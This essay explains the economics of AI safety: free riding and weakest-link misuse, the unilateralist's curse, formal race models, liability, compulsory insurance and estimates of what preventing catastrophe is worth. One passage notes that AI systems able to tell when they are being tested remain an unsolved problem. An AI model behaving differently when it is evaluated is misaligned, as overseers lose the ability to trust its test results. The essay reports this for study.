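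Deliberate misuse is much closer to a pure weakest-link problem, because a person who wants help with a weapon can go to whichever capable model refuses least. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed models. Users can remove their safeguards fairly easily. A small group that invents an excellent safeguard for closed models may therefore protect the world against some kinds of misuse for only a few months.

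A method discovered by a small group is most likely to lower risk when it is cheap, improves the product, or only needs to be used by a few developers. It also helps if the group can build the method into software that everyone already relies on, since users then don't each have to decide to adopt it. Adoption can also spread without enforcement. Barrett notes that once enough countries have adopted some technologies, the rest find it in their own interest to follow. For AI, this might happen if large customers or insurers came to expect a particular safeguard. A method is likely to go unused when it slows the product down, when most of the harm it prevents would fall on outsiders, or when the people who need to use it don't believe in the danger.

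Bengio and colleagues write that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. For AI-generated images of child abuse, they describe the science as comparatively mature and the lack of standards and adoption as the main constraint. Their statement has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, many of them researchers, who would have had more to gain by asking only for research. Existing methods do not cover every danger, however. Bengio and colleagues treat AI systems that can tell when they are being tested as a problem that still needs new methods.

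Governments could require adoption, but requirements don't always last. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a 2023 American order that required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. That requirement ended after a change of administration.

The best form of legal liability also depends on the type of good. If efforts add up, Varian shows that a court can get the right result through strict liability, by making the party that can prevent failure at the lowest cost pay for the harm to everyone else. This is generally inadequate when protection depends on the weakest link. A court should then set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fall below it. The standard gives each participant a reason to do its part and establishes which of the many possible levels of effort they should all match. For AI, a court might treat the use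 of an established safeguard as the standard, though it could apply this only to developers within its jurisdiction.

### When safety research adds to the danger

Companies have most reason to adopt safety work that also improves their systems, but this work can add to the danger. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Their example is interpretability, the study of how an AI model arrives at its outputs, which might help people both supervise a model and build more sophisticated and riskier applications. If a method halves the chance that any one system causes a disaster, but leads companies to deploy three times as many equally powerful systems, the expected number of disasters rises by half.

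*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), a philosophical paper, takes the worry further. It accepts that AI threatens humanity's existence, but argues that under certain assumptions safety measures are themselves dangerous. One set of assumptions is that AI will fail badly sooner or later, that more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, and that safety measures mainly postpone the failure until systems are more powerful. The conclusion doesn't follow if people can learn from small failures, or if good enough safety measures can prevent the large one. The paper presents the argument as a challenge to examine these assumptions, and considers several responses.

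Blomquist and colleagues suggest limiting the danger by sharing sensitive findings selectively or through trusted intermediaries. But a method that only a few trusted companies know about cannot protect the users of other companies' systems. Secrecy is also hard to keep if several teams make the same discovery, because any one of them can publish it.

### When one mistaken actor is enough

Barrett lists geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, as a single best effort, because one country could cool the planet for everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the same example as a warning. If twenty countries can each release cooling particles into the atmosphere, and nineteen judge that this would do more harm than good, the twentieth can still go ahead, so needing only one country is an advantage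 only if that country judges correctly.

Let p be the chance that an actor wrongly judges a harmful project to be beneficial. If N actors judge independently, and any of them can go ahead alone, then

P(at least one acts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten actors each err 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. This is the same calculation as for the ten research teams, so the conditions that make a discovery likely also make a blunder likely. To keep the group's risk down to 10 per cent, each actor would have to err only about 1 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the actors err independently. If all ten rely on the same study, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one errs falls towards 10 per cent.

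Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. Each actor estimates the project's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic estimate determines whether the project happens. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who in 1859 had a few rabbits brought from England to Australia for hunting. Many others could have done so and had not. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

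An AI developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is in a similar position. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) stresses that nobody can reverse such a release, and considers a model with expert knowledge of viruses, which could enable unskilled people to make biological weapons. If ten companies had such a model, it would become public if any one of them released it, however cautious the other nine were. The curse is milder when people can undo a mistake, though undoing it still costs money.

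The reverse problem arises when any participant can block a project, as with the pledge that binds only if all ten companies sign. If the pledge is worthwhile but each company has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it worthless, it has a 65 per cent chance of failing.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which well-meaning actors should be less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to follow it:

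- The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding. This is difficult if they don't know who the others are, and dangerous if the evidence is itself the hazard, such as a recipe for a virus.
- Each can correct his own estimate by asking what the project is probably worth if he turns out to be its greatest enthusiast. In one of the paper's examples, good and bad projects are equally common and errors are typically as large as the real differences between projects. Two actors should then go ahead only if their estimate is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and four actors only if it is more than 1.
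- They can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a vote. With ten independent actors who each err 10 per cent of the time, a majority would be wrong about once in 6,800 votes.

Deferring to a group has worked at least once in biology. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar the next year produced guidelines. But deferring to national law leaves the same problem between countries, since the most optimistic country will permit what the others forbid. It is also unclear who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, this excludes people who might be harmed and people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea.

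The main objection is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied most of their peers. Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them evidently thought it wrong to leak them. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones. They also suggest that earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independence, and that modern science may no longer benefit from this effect because it already rewards originality.

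*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, finds this unconvincing because loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things still hold people back. It argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. Where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, it recommends relying on arguments about the specific harm. One commenter proposed a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would preserve the variety of opinion that makes a group's judgement valuable. Another pointed out that the model assumes everyone aims for the common good. If most people who stay silent are protecting themselves, as may have been true of the Pentagon Papers, their silence is poor evidence that speaking out would do harm.

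Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often keep the curse under control. He argues that a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch the dangers. He expects the curse to matter most where there are no such later checks: with small chances of enormous harm, in poorly regulated fields and with new technologies. He worried about experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous because ordinary scientific review was not designed for risks of that size. He placed future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three categories.

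## Models of companies choosing between speed and safety

A company in a race may judge a risk correctly and still take it, because precautions would give a rival time to get ahead. This differs from the unilateralist's curse, in which well-meaning people cause harm because they misjudge a risk. Formal models of such competition differ in how much safety they predict. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about whether the winner takes the whole prize and who bears the harm from an accident.

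### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random skill level, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a less skilled team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's system is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

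A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. If e is 0, a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, and that all n teams take the same precautions. A team that cuts its own precautions by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. But it also makes its own victory less safe by d, which matters in the 1 in n cases where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

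(d/μ) × e × s = d/n, so s = μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1

Below that maximum, doubling either the number of teams or their hostility toward each other halves their precautions. If skill varies more (a higher μ), carelessness less often decides who wins, so the teams take more precautions.

If every team knows the others' skill and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, the second team can overtake only by taking precautions lower than s − Δ, where s is the leader's level of precautions. Its expected payoff would then be at most s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win, where e is the hostility between teams. The leader is secure only if s is no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.5, the leader can take precautions of at most 0.4 and stay secure, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

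The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 1, assuming that a leader who knows the others' skill takes the most precautions it safely can.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Danger if nobody knows anyone's skill | Danger if everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In the model in *Racing to the precipice*, two mildly hostile teams take full precautions if neither knows who is ahead. If both know, the leading team often has too small a lead to take full precautions and stay ahead. The paper describes this effect of information as surprising. The model assumes that teams already know exactly how dangerous carelessness is, so the result is not an argument against publishing findings about danger.

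The percentages depend on a scale nobody has measured, and they are not forecasts. The direction of each effect is more informative. A merger lowers n, and an agreement to share the prize lowers e, so either could make the race safer without anyone becoming more altruistic.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI race* notes that the model fits any technology where the first team to succeed gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and teams can speed up by relaxing their precautions. Today's AI market fits the second condition better than the first, since several companies sell competing systems and one that is a few months late can still find customers. But the model may still apply if companies believe that the first to succeed will get most of the benefits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) quotes the heads of leading AI companies on how completely they expect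 advanced AI to change the world, and argues that what matters for competition is whether they believe it.

### When cutting corners is worth the risk

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) reaches a more conditional conclusion with a later model. Developers choose whether to follow safety procedures over the course of a race, and the more successful strategies spread through the population. Developers who skip the procedures move faster but may suffer a setback or get caught. When the prize is close, those who ignore safety tend to win. Even then, each developer's interests conflict with the collective interest only within a certain range of risk, so regulating every case could do harm.

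A simplified example shows how such a range arises. Two companies compete for a product worth $100 million, or $125 million if it arrives early. If both are careful, each wins half the time and can expect $50 million on average. A company that cuts corners against a careful rival always finishes first, and early, but has a chance p of a setback that destroys the product. It can expect $125 million × (1 − p), which is more than $50 million if p is below 60 per cent. If both cut corners, they can expect the same amount between them, which is more than the $100 million they get from being careful only if p is below 20 per cent.

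Below 20 per cent, the two companies are better off if both cut corners. Between 20 and 60 per cent, each is tempted to cut corners, although both would do better if neither did. Above 60 per cent, neither company gains by cutting corners when its rival is careful.

In this example the companies bear the whole loss. If a setback also costs outsiders $1 billion, carelessness benefits society only when p is below about 2 per cent, but the companies are still tempted to be careless when p is as high as 60 per cent. The case for leaving risk-takers alone is therefore much weaker for technologies that can hurt bystanders. Han and colleagues also found that their results held when risk-taking caused collective setbacks, but those setbacks were shared among the racers and did not fall on people outside the race.

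### One provider and several clients

Most AI companies also sell to customers who dislike accidents. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a provider that rents out a language model to several competing client companies. One example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The game has four stages:

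1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each client bargains with the provider over an access fee.
3. Each client decides how much to invest in further safety training for its own version.
4. The clients decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

At each stage the companies anticipate what will follow, so one solves the game from the last stage backwards. Accidents cost a client money through lost reputation or fines, and they add to its cost per unit sold:

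cost per unit = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider has used and k is the amount the client adds. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data help less with a particular client's task. The constant a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β sets how quickly more data reduce accidents.

A client with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking sales from the other clients. Its own profit therefore rises by more than the group's joint profit, and it invests more in safety than would maximise joint profit. For example, Tsoy's formulas imply that with five clients and accident costs inversely proportional to safety data, clients with moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) reach a level of safety 53 per cent above the one that maximises joint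 profit. For very similar products (0.8), the level is 91 per cent above.

That is too much from the owners' point of view, but not necessarily from anyone else's. Counting what consumers gain from buying the products as well, the clients' level is about 3 per cent too low in the first of the two cases and 9 per cent too high in the second. This broader measure still leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

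The provider has the opposite problem. Its safety work benefits every client, but it can bargain for only part of that benefit. If the provider and its clients have equal bargaining power, ρ is one half, and clients pay by subscription, the provider uses only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. It uses even less under usage-based fees. Like the ten companies in the $50 million project example, the clients would gain by jointly paying for more safety work. But each negotiates separately with the provider and takes the other deals as given.

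As long as the clients also invest, however, the provider's underinvestment doesn't make the final products less safe, because each client tops up the provider's work to the level it wants. The industry loses money instead, since five clients each pay for training that the provider could have done once. With enough clients, the provider's return becomes so large that it does all the work itself, and the safety of every product then depends on one company.

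In this model, minimum safety standards never reduce safety, whether they apply to the provider or to the clients, though this result assumes perfect enforcement. If a standard is too strict, clients may stop using the technology or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy contrasts the safety result with an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, in which weak regulation of one provider and one client can backfire.

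The model covers ordinary errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. Ordinary errors happen often enough for a company to see how quickly more training reduces them, and they annoy its clients. A catastrophe may happen only once, with no earlier cases to learn from, and most of the victims may never have been the company's clients. The model also assumes that safety training doesn't make the product less useful, and that access to AI doesn't let one client drive the others out of business.

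Trout finds a similar divide in the wider literature on accidents. Legal liability matters much more when the victims are strangers than when they are customers, because competition and reputation already give companies some reason to protect customers. Companies selling close substitutes may even take too much care. When the victims are strangers, competition can lower safety if research has a large upfront cost, because each competitor has fewer sales over which to spread it. Competition can also lower safety if rivals can copy the findings.

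### Damage that a company cannot pay for

Strict liability makes a company pay for any harm it causes, even if it was careful. In principle, this should lead it to take every precaution that is worth the cost. But a company cannot pay out more than it has. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it could cause more damage than it could pay for. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the standard economic analysis of such parties.

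Suppose a company worth $100 billion could cause $10 trillion of damage. If the disaster happens, the owners lose at most $100 billion, or 1 per cent of the harm. A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 prevents an average of $5 billion of harm a year, but saves the owners only $50 million a year. They would refuse to spend $1 billion a year on it, although doing so would leave society $4 billion a year better off.

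Liability gives owners no incentive to take precautions that make a disaster smaller without making it less likely. An emergency shutdown system might cut the damage from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, but the owners would lose the same $100 billion either way.

The economist T. Randolph Beard noticed an opposite effect, which encourages spending on safety. If a company goes bankrupt, its owners would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, so precautions cost them slightly less than the full price. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of bankruptcy, the discount is about a tenth of a cent on the dollar, which is too little to matter for rare disasters.

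Owners also lose future profits if their company fails. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric showed that this can make a company more careful than the basic theory predicts, and even too careful, if a lawsuit is the most likely cause of failure. If the company is more likely to fail by running out of money, it cuts spending on safety further than its limited assets alone would explain. Trout thinks the second case describes many AI start-ups, which make large losses and whose managers worry more about losing investors next year if they fall behind than about a distant lawsuit.

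According to Trout, studies of environmental damage find strong evidence that companies with few assets take less care, but he concludes that this is not the main problem at the largest AI developers. He considers whether they could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay that, while several start-ups probably could not. OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, would have depended on investors being willing to put in more money.

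The conclusion holds for a $20 billion accident but may not hold for a much larger one. A company worth $3 trillion could pay at most 30 per cent of a $10 trillion loss. If the disaster killed everyone, no court would be left to award damages, so the prospect of a lawsuit would not deter anyone.

### Compulsory insurance

The state can require insurance from a company that could not be made to pay for a disaster, known as a judgment-proof company. The insurer charges a yearly premium based on the risk, so the company pays for the risk before any disaster happens. If a $2 billion policy has a 1 per cent chance each year of paying out in full, the fair premium is $20 million a year. A company that halves the risk, and can prove it to the insurer, saves $10 million a year. Without the requirement, a judgment-proof company has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay.

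Insurance also gives companies less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for the damage (moral hazard). It improves safety only if the insurer more than offsets this, for example by inspecting the company, making it bear part of each loss, or refusing to cover it until it fixes a fault. Trout cites studies of pollution insurance in which coverage for frequent small leaks sometimes made companies less careful, while coverage for rare, severe spills tended to reduce accidents.

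Premiums alone would not stop a race because, as Trout points out, companies paying fair premiums would face the same choice between safety and speed as before. A minimum level of precaution required by every policy could help. In the race model with five fully hostile teams, each takes precautions of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If insurers refused to cover any team below 0.6, all five would choose 0.6, the chance of disaster would fall to 40 per cent, and no team would have a smaller chance of winning. Government regulation could do the same, but insurers may know more about the risk or adjust faster.

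Trout proposes requiring only the few most advanced developers to each carry at least $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophic risks. He would bar them from using subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, since such subsidiaries don't assess the risk independently. Insurers he spoke to suggested that a few might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. He expects that none would voluntarily offer much more than $500 million.

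He proposes pushing all the leading developers into a common pool covered by one insurer. The developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as the American nuclear industry eventually did. If they failed to agree, the state could force insurance companies to cover them jointly.

### A pool that pays for research

Such a pool might fund safety research that no developer would fund alone. In the earlier example, a $50 million project would save each of ten companies $20 million in accidents and lawsuits. A mutual that insured all ten against those losses would save $200 million in claims, so it would pay for the project and add $5 million to each company's premiums. Because companies would have to be insured through the mutual to operate, none could benefit without paying, as they could under a voluntary agreement.

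American car insurers have jointly funded an institute that studies crashes and rates vehicle safety. Cooperating was easier for three large insurers than it would have been for millions of drivers, though Trout describes such cooperation as the exception.

The pool would still count only losses it has to pay for. It would turn down the $300 million project unless the law made the ten companies liable for enough of the $800 million that outsiders would gain from it. Its cover would also be far too small for the largest disasters. In the $10 trillion example, the precaution was worth $5 billion a year to society and $50 million to the company's owners. It would be worth only $1 million a year to an insurer with $2 billion at stake. Raising the cover to $20 billion would increase that to $10 million, still less than what it was worth to the owners.

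Insurance therefore creates the strongest financial incentive to prevent accidents when they would cost up to a few billion dollars. Trout accepts that no commercial insurer can cover human extinction, but argues that preventing smaller catastrophes should also prevent larger ones to the extent that they have the same causes. That seems plausible for a stolen model or a badly supervised AI agent, but less plausible for a danger that first appears in systems much more capable than any that have caused insured losses.

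Even below that ceiling, the scheme can fail in several ways:

- If the requirement is broad but the cover is small, with limits of around $100 million, insurers will probably exclude catastrophes where the law lets them, and wait for claims data on the rest before studying the risks.
- If several insurers compete, one that pays for research may lose its newly safer customers to a rival that offers them a lower price. This is the original free-rider problem, moved from developers to insurers.
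- If courts ask only whether a company followed normal industry practice, an insurer with a monopoly may prefer to keep that practice undemanding, because research that raised the standard would expose its other customers to lawsuits. Trout therefore favours strict liability. This conflicts with Varian's advice for weakest-link goods, which was to set a standard of care.
- Insurers can reduce claims without reducing harm, for instance by helping a customer keep damaging information out of court. Some cyber insurers have done this.
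- Harm may appear only after the responsible company has closed, as happened with asbestos, or may come from a criminal's deliberate misuse, which insurers struggle to prevent.

Insurers may also be unable to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. They have priced some catastrophic risks fairly well once they recognised them, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic caught them unprepared. Trout replies that governments did not foresee these events any better, and that even crude premiums based on the size of a company's operations would discourage companies from expanding too fast. Such premiums would slow the riskiest activity but would not reward companies for doing it more safely.

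A pool would probably fund a narrow range of research, too. It would have reason to pay for tests of dangerous capabilities and for ways to control the AI agents its members already sell. Trout doesn't expect it to fund research into entirely new and safer ways of building AI that are unrelated to those products, so public grants would still have to pay for that work.

His case is qualitative, and he does not estimate how much safer insurance would make the industry. He works for a company that sells AI insurance, although he states that it did not fund the research. Several of the failures listed here come from his own article.

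## Estimates of what preventing a catastrophe is worth

An insurer values a precaution by the claims it prevents, so it ignores most of the harm a catastrophe would do. Governments use a broader method to decide whether to build a crash barrier or regulate a pollutant. They put a money value on small reductions in people's risk of dying and compare it with the cost. Economists and philosophers have recently applied this method to technological catastrophes. Their results suggest how much protection is worth buying and provide a test of the free-rider explanation. If one country would gain by paying for protection on its own, free riding between countries cannot fully explain why it doesn't.

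### From $10 million a life to $100,000 a person

American agencies estimate the value of preventing a death from how much people pay for products such as smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. It applies to small changes in risk and is not a price anyone would accept to die.

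Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied this value to a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone:

$10 million × 1% = $100,000 per person

American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so avoiding this risk would be worth more than a year's income. The sum is so large because it covers the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, the payment spread over that time is roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year.

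Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He admits that nobody has shown 4 per cent to be the right amount. The $100,000 is the value of removing the risk completely, which no one knows how to do, so a sensible budget depends on how much of the risk the money would remove.

### Jones's model

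In Jones's model, one person represents the whole population. For ten years, this person divides income between consumption and reducing the danger. The danger then either kills everyone or passes. A single decision-maker has nobody to free ride on, so the model describes what a country would choose if its people could decide together.

If the country spends a total of k years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is

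risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ᵏ]

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. Jones sets δ₀ at 1 per cent and both φ and ξ at one half. Spending a year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, and no amount of money could bring it below 0.5 per cent. He chose these values as plausible starting points and had no data to estimate them from.

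In Jones's model, the person keeps spending on prevention until the last dollar does only as much good as it would if consumed. Jones finds that this comes to 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. He then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
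| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

Every row except the last ignores future generations. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values, including an initial risk from 0 to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent, mostly where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed an initial risk of up to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent.

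These shares are hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of a life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 working paper, whose formula measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of sacrifice as one. With that corrected, the best share in the baseline case is zero, and spending is worthwhile only when the initial risk is above about 2.4 per cent. At 5 per cent, the lower of the two median answers that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, the best share would be about 8 per cent. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages are probably too high as well.

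Jones has since repeated his main results, and in an interview with Gilson (2026) he recommended spending at least 1 per cent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. He also made a more modest claim in slides from August 2025, that $100 billion a year is straightforward to justify. Ten years of that spending would cost about $3,000 per person, and would be worth it if it lowered the risk of death from 1 per cent to 0.97 per cent. The spending would have to be about two and a half times as effective as in his baseline, which is quite possible, since the first projects in a neglected field tend to be the best.

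Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe, even on the very low estimates of AI risk that they attribute to the computer scientist Yann LeCun. But they assume that the payment makes a good outcome certain, so their figure is an upper limit and is of little use in deciding how much to spend on measures that may not work.

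### A programme for the United States

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make this more concrete by listing things the American government could buy. They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85 per cent per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of under 9 billion. An American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is therefore about 1 per cent, or about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

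Their shopping list for the decade comes to about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion:

- about $176 billion for the Biden administration's plans against biological threats, such as prototype vaccines and better protective equipment
- about $122 billion for a network that would monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens
- up to $10 billion for reducing the risk of nuclear war
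- up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance
- $0.8 billion for the body that supports the Biological Weapons Convention

AI accounts for more than half of the risk in their estimates but only about 3 per cent of the cost.

They assume that the whole programme would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by 0.1 × 5/9, or about 0.055 percentage points.
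2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The costs come now and the benefits after ten years, so they discount the benefits by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The programme therefore passes the cost-benefit test, even though the estimate leaves out foreign lives and smaller disasters. Americans who are already alive would gain about 80 per cent of the years of life the programme saves, and their share of the benefit, about $517 billion, would by itself cover the cost.

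The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a thousand worlds that fit what we know about our own, and they think it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. On their cautious values, the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, so its benefits would fall short of its cost if the true effect were half what they assume. With their best guess of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. But on Jones's baseline curve, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by only about 0.005 points. The two estimates cover different dangers, but the size of the gap suggests that the effect of such spending is very uncertain.

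Shulman and Thornley have a stronger case for the biological part of the programme, which costs about $30 billion a year. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which implies a risk of about 1 per cent a year. Lowering that risk by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, so the biological measures could pay for themselves. This calculation doesn't require guessing the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

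### What this implies about free riding

If Shulman and Thornley are right, the United States meets Olson's condition for paying alone, because it would gain $646 billion from a $400 billion programme even if no other country contributed. Free riding between countries therefore doesn't explain why the United States passes up this programme. It may explain why the United States doesn't buy protection that is worth its cost only to the world as a whole. Shulman and Thornley's example is a measure that has the same effect but costs $1 trillion, which only a coalition of countries could justify.

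People within the country can still free ride. Taxpayers have to pay for a programme once Congress approves it, but somebody first has to persuade Congress. Shulman and Thornley point out that few people have an interest in working to make the world safer, though many would benefit.

That may be part of the answer, but voters and politicians support plenty of spending that hardly anyone campaigned for at their own expense. So something else must make catastrophes especially easy to neglect.

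### Why governments neglect prevention

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, offers several explanations for this underfunding in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture he gave in May. One is that people not yet born have no say in today's budgets. This matters a great deal for projects such as refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, since these would save few people alive today. It matters less for the programme above, which is worthwhile for living voters.

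Leigh also notes that the risk of extinction is hard to measure. About 1 house in 300 catches fire each year, so a city can work out how many firefighters to employ, but there is no comparable record for extinction. He worries that officials' estimates may be too low, though without a record they could also be too high. This makes it harder for officials to justify spending on extinction risk than on firefighting, where they can cite last year's fires.

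When prevention works, nothing happens, so politicians have little to show voters, while crisis response is much more visible. Leigh recalls that SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika had all served as warnings before 2020, yet many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and tests when COVID-19 arrived. Even the pandemic did little to change this. According to Shulman and Thornley, a later American law on pandemic preparedness contained only about $2 billion of new spending, and Congress dropped another $2.7 billion from a larger bill. By then voters knew that pandemics happen and roughly what they cost, so the invisibility of successful prevention explains this case better than unmeasured risk does.

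Leigh's last explanation is that voters have little reason to pay attention to these risks. A voter who spends a month studying engineered viruses will have almost no effect on policy, so it is reasonable not to bother. Politicians then gain little by taking up the subject. This is also free riding, but on other people's attention instead of their money. It might explain why so few people ask for protection that would benefit them.

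Leigh supports these explanations with reasoning and historical examples but does not try to measure how much each contributes. Climate change offers a rough comparison, because climate protection is a global public good and many of its beneficiaries are not yet born. If free riding and future people's lack of a vote were decisive, one would expect the United States to spend very little on it. Lashkari, in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, puts American spending on mitigating and preventing climate change at about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent, apparently of GDP. He notes, however, that climate change has more predictable trends and more concrete disasters than AI. Some of the spending also buys other useful things, such as power stations, which makes the comparison less exact.

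### Doubts about the estimates

Governments might also be right to spend little if the dangers are small or nobody knows how to reduce them. In that case, free riding and politics aren't needed to explain the low spending.

The estimates of risk are open to dispute. The survey Jones uses asked 2,778 AI researchers, whose median answer for extinction or similarly severe harm was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Lashkari lists biases that can distort such answers, including overconfidence and giving too much weight to dangers that come easily to mind. He also quotes critics who object that people already worried about extinction funded and framed the survey. Ord's estimates are one philosopher's judgement, although Shulman and Thornley compare them with several others. Shulman and Thornley consider the estimates for AI the most speculative, because nuclear weapons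 and engineered pathogens already exist and human-level AI does not.

A higher estimate of the risk does not always strengthen the case for spending. The philosopher David Thorstad shows this in *High risk, low reward* with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction. Humanity can expect about four more centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century's value in both cases. The cut removes more risk in the more dangerous world, but survivors there soon face the next threat. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value because of the people who might live in the far future. His argument largely does not affect calculations that count only people alive today,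 as most in this section do.

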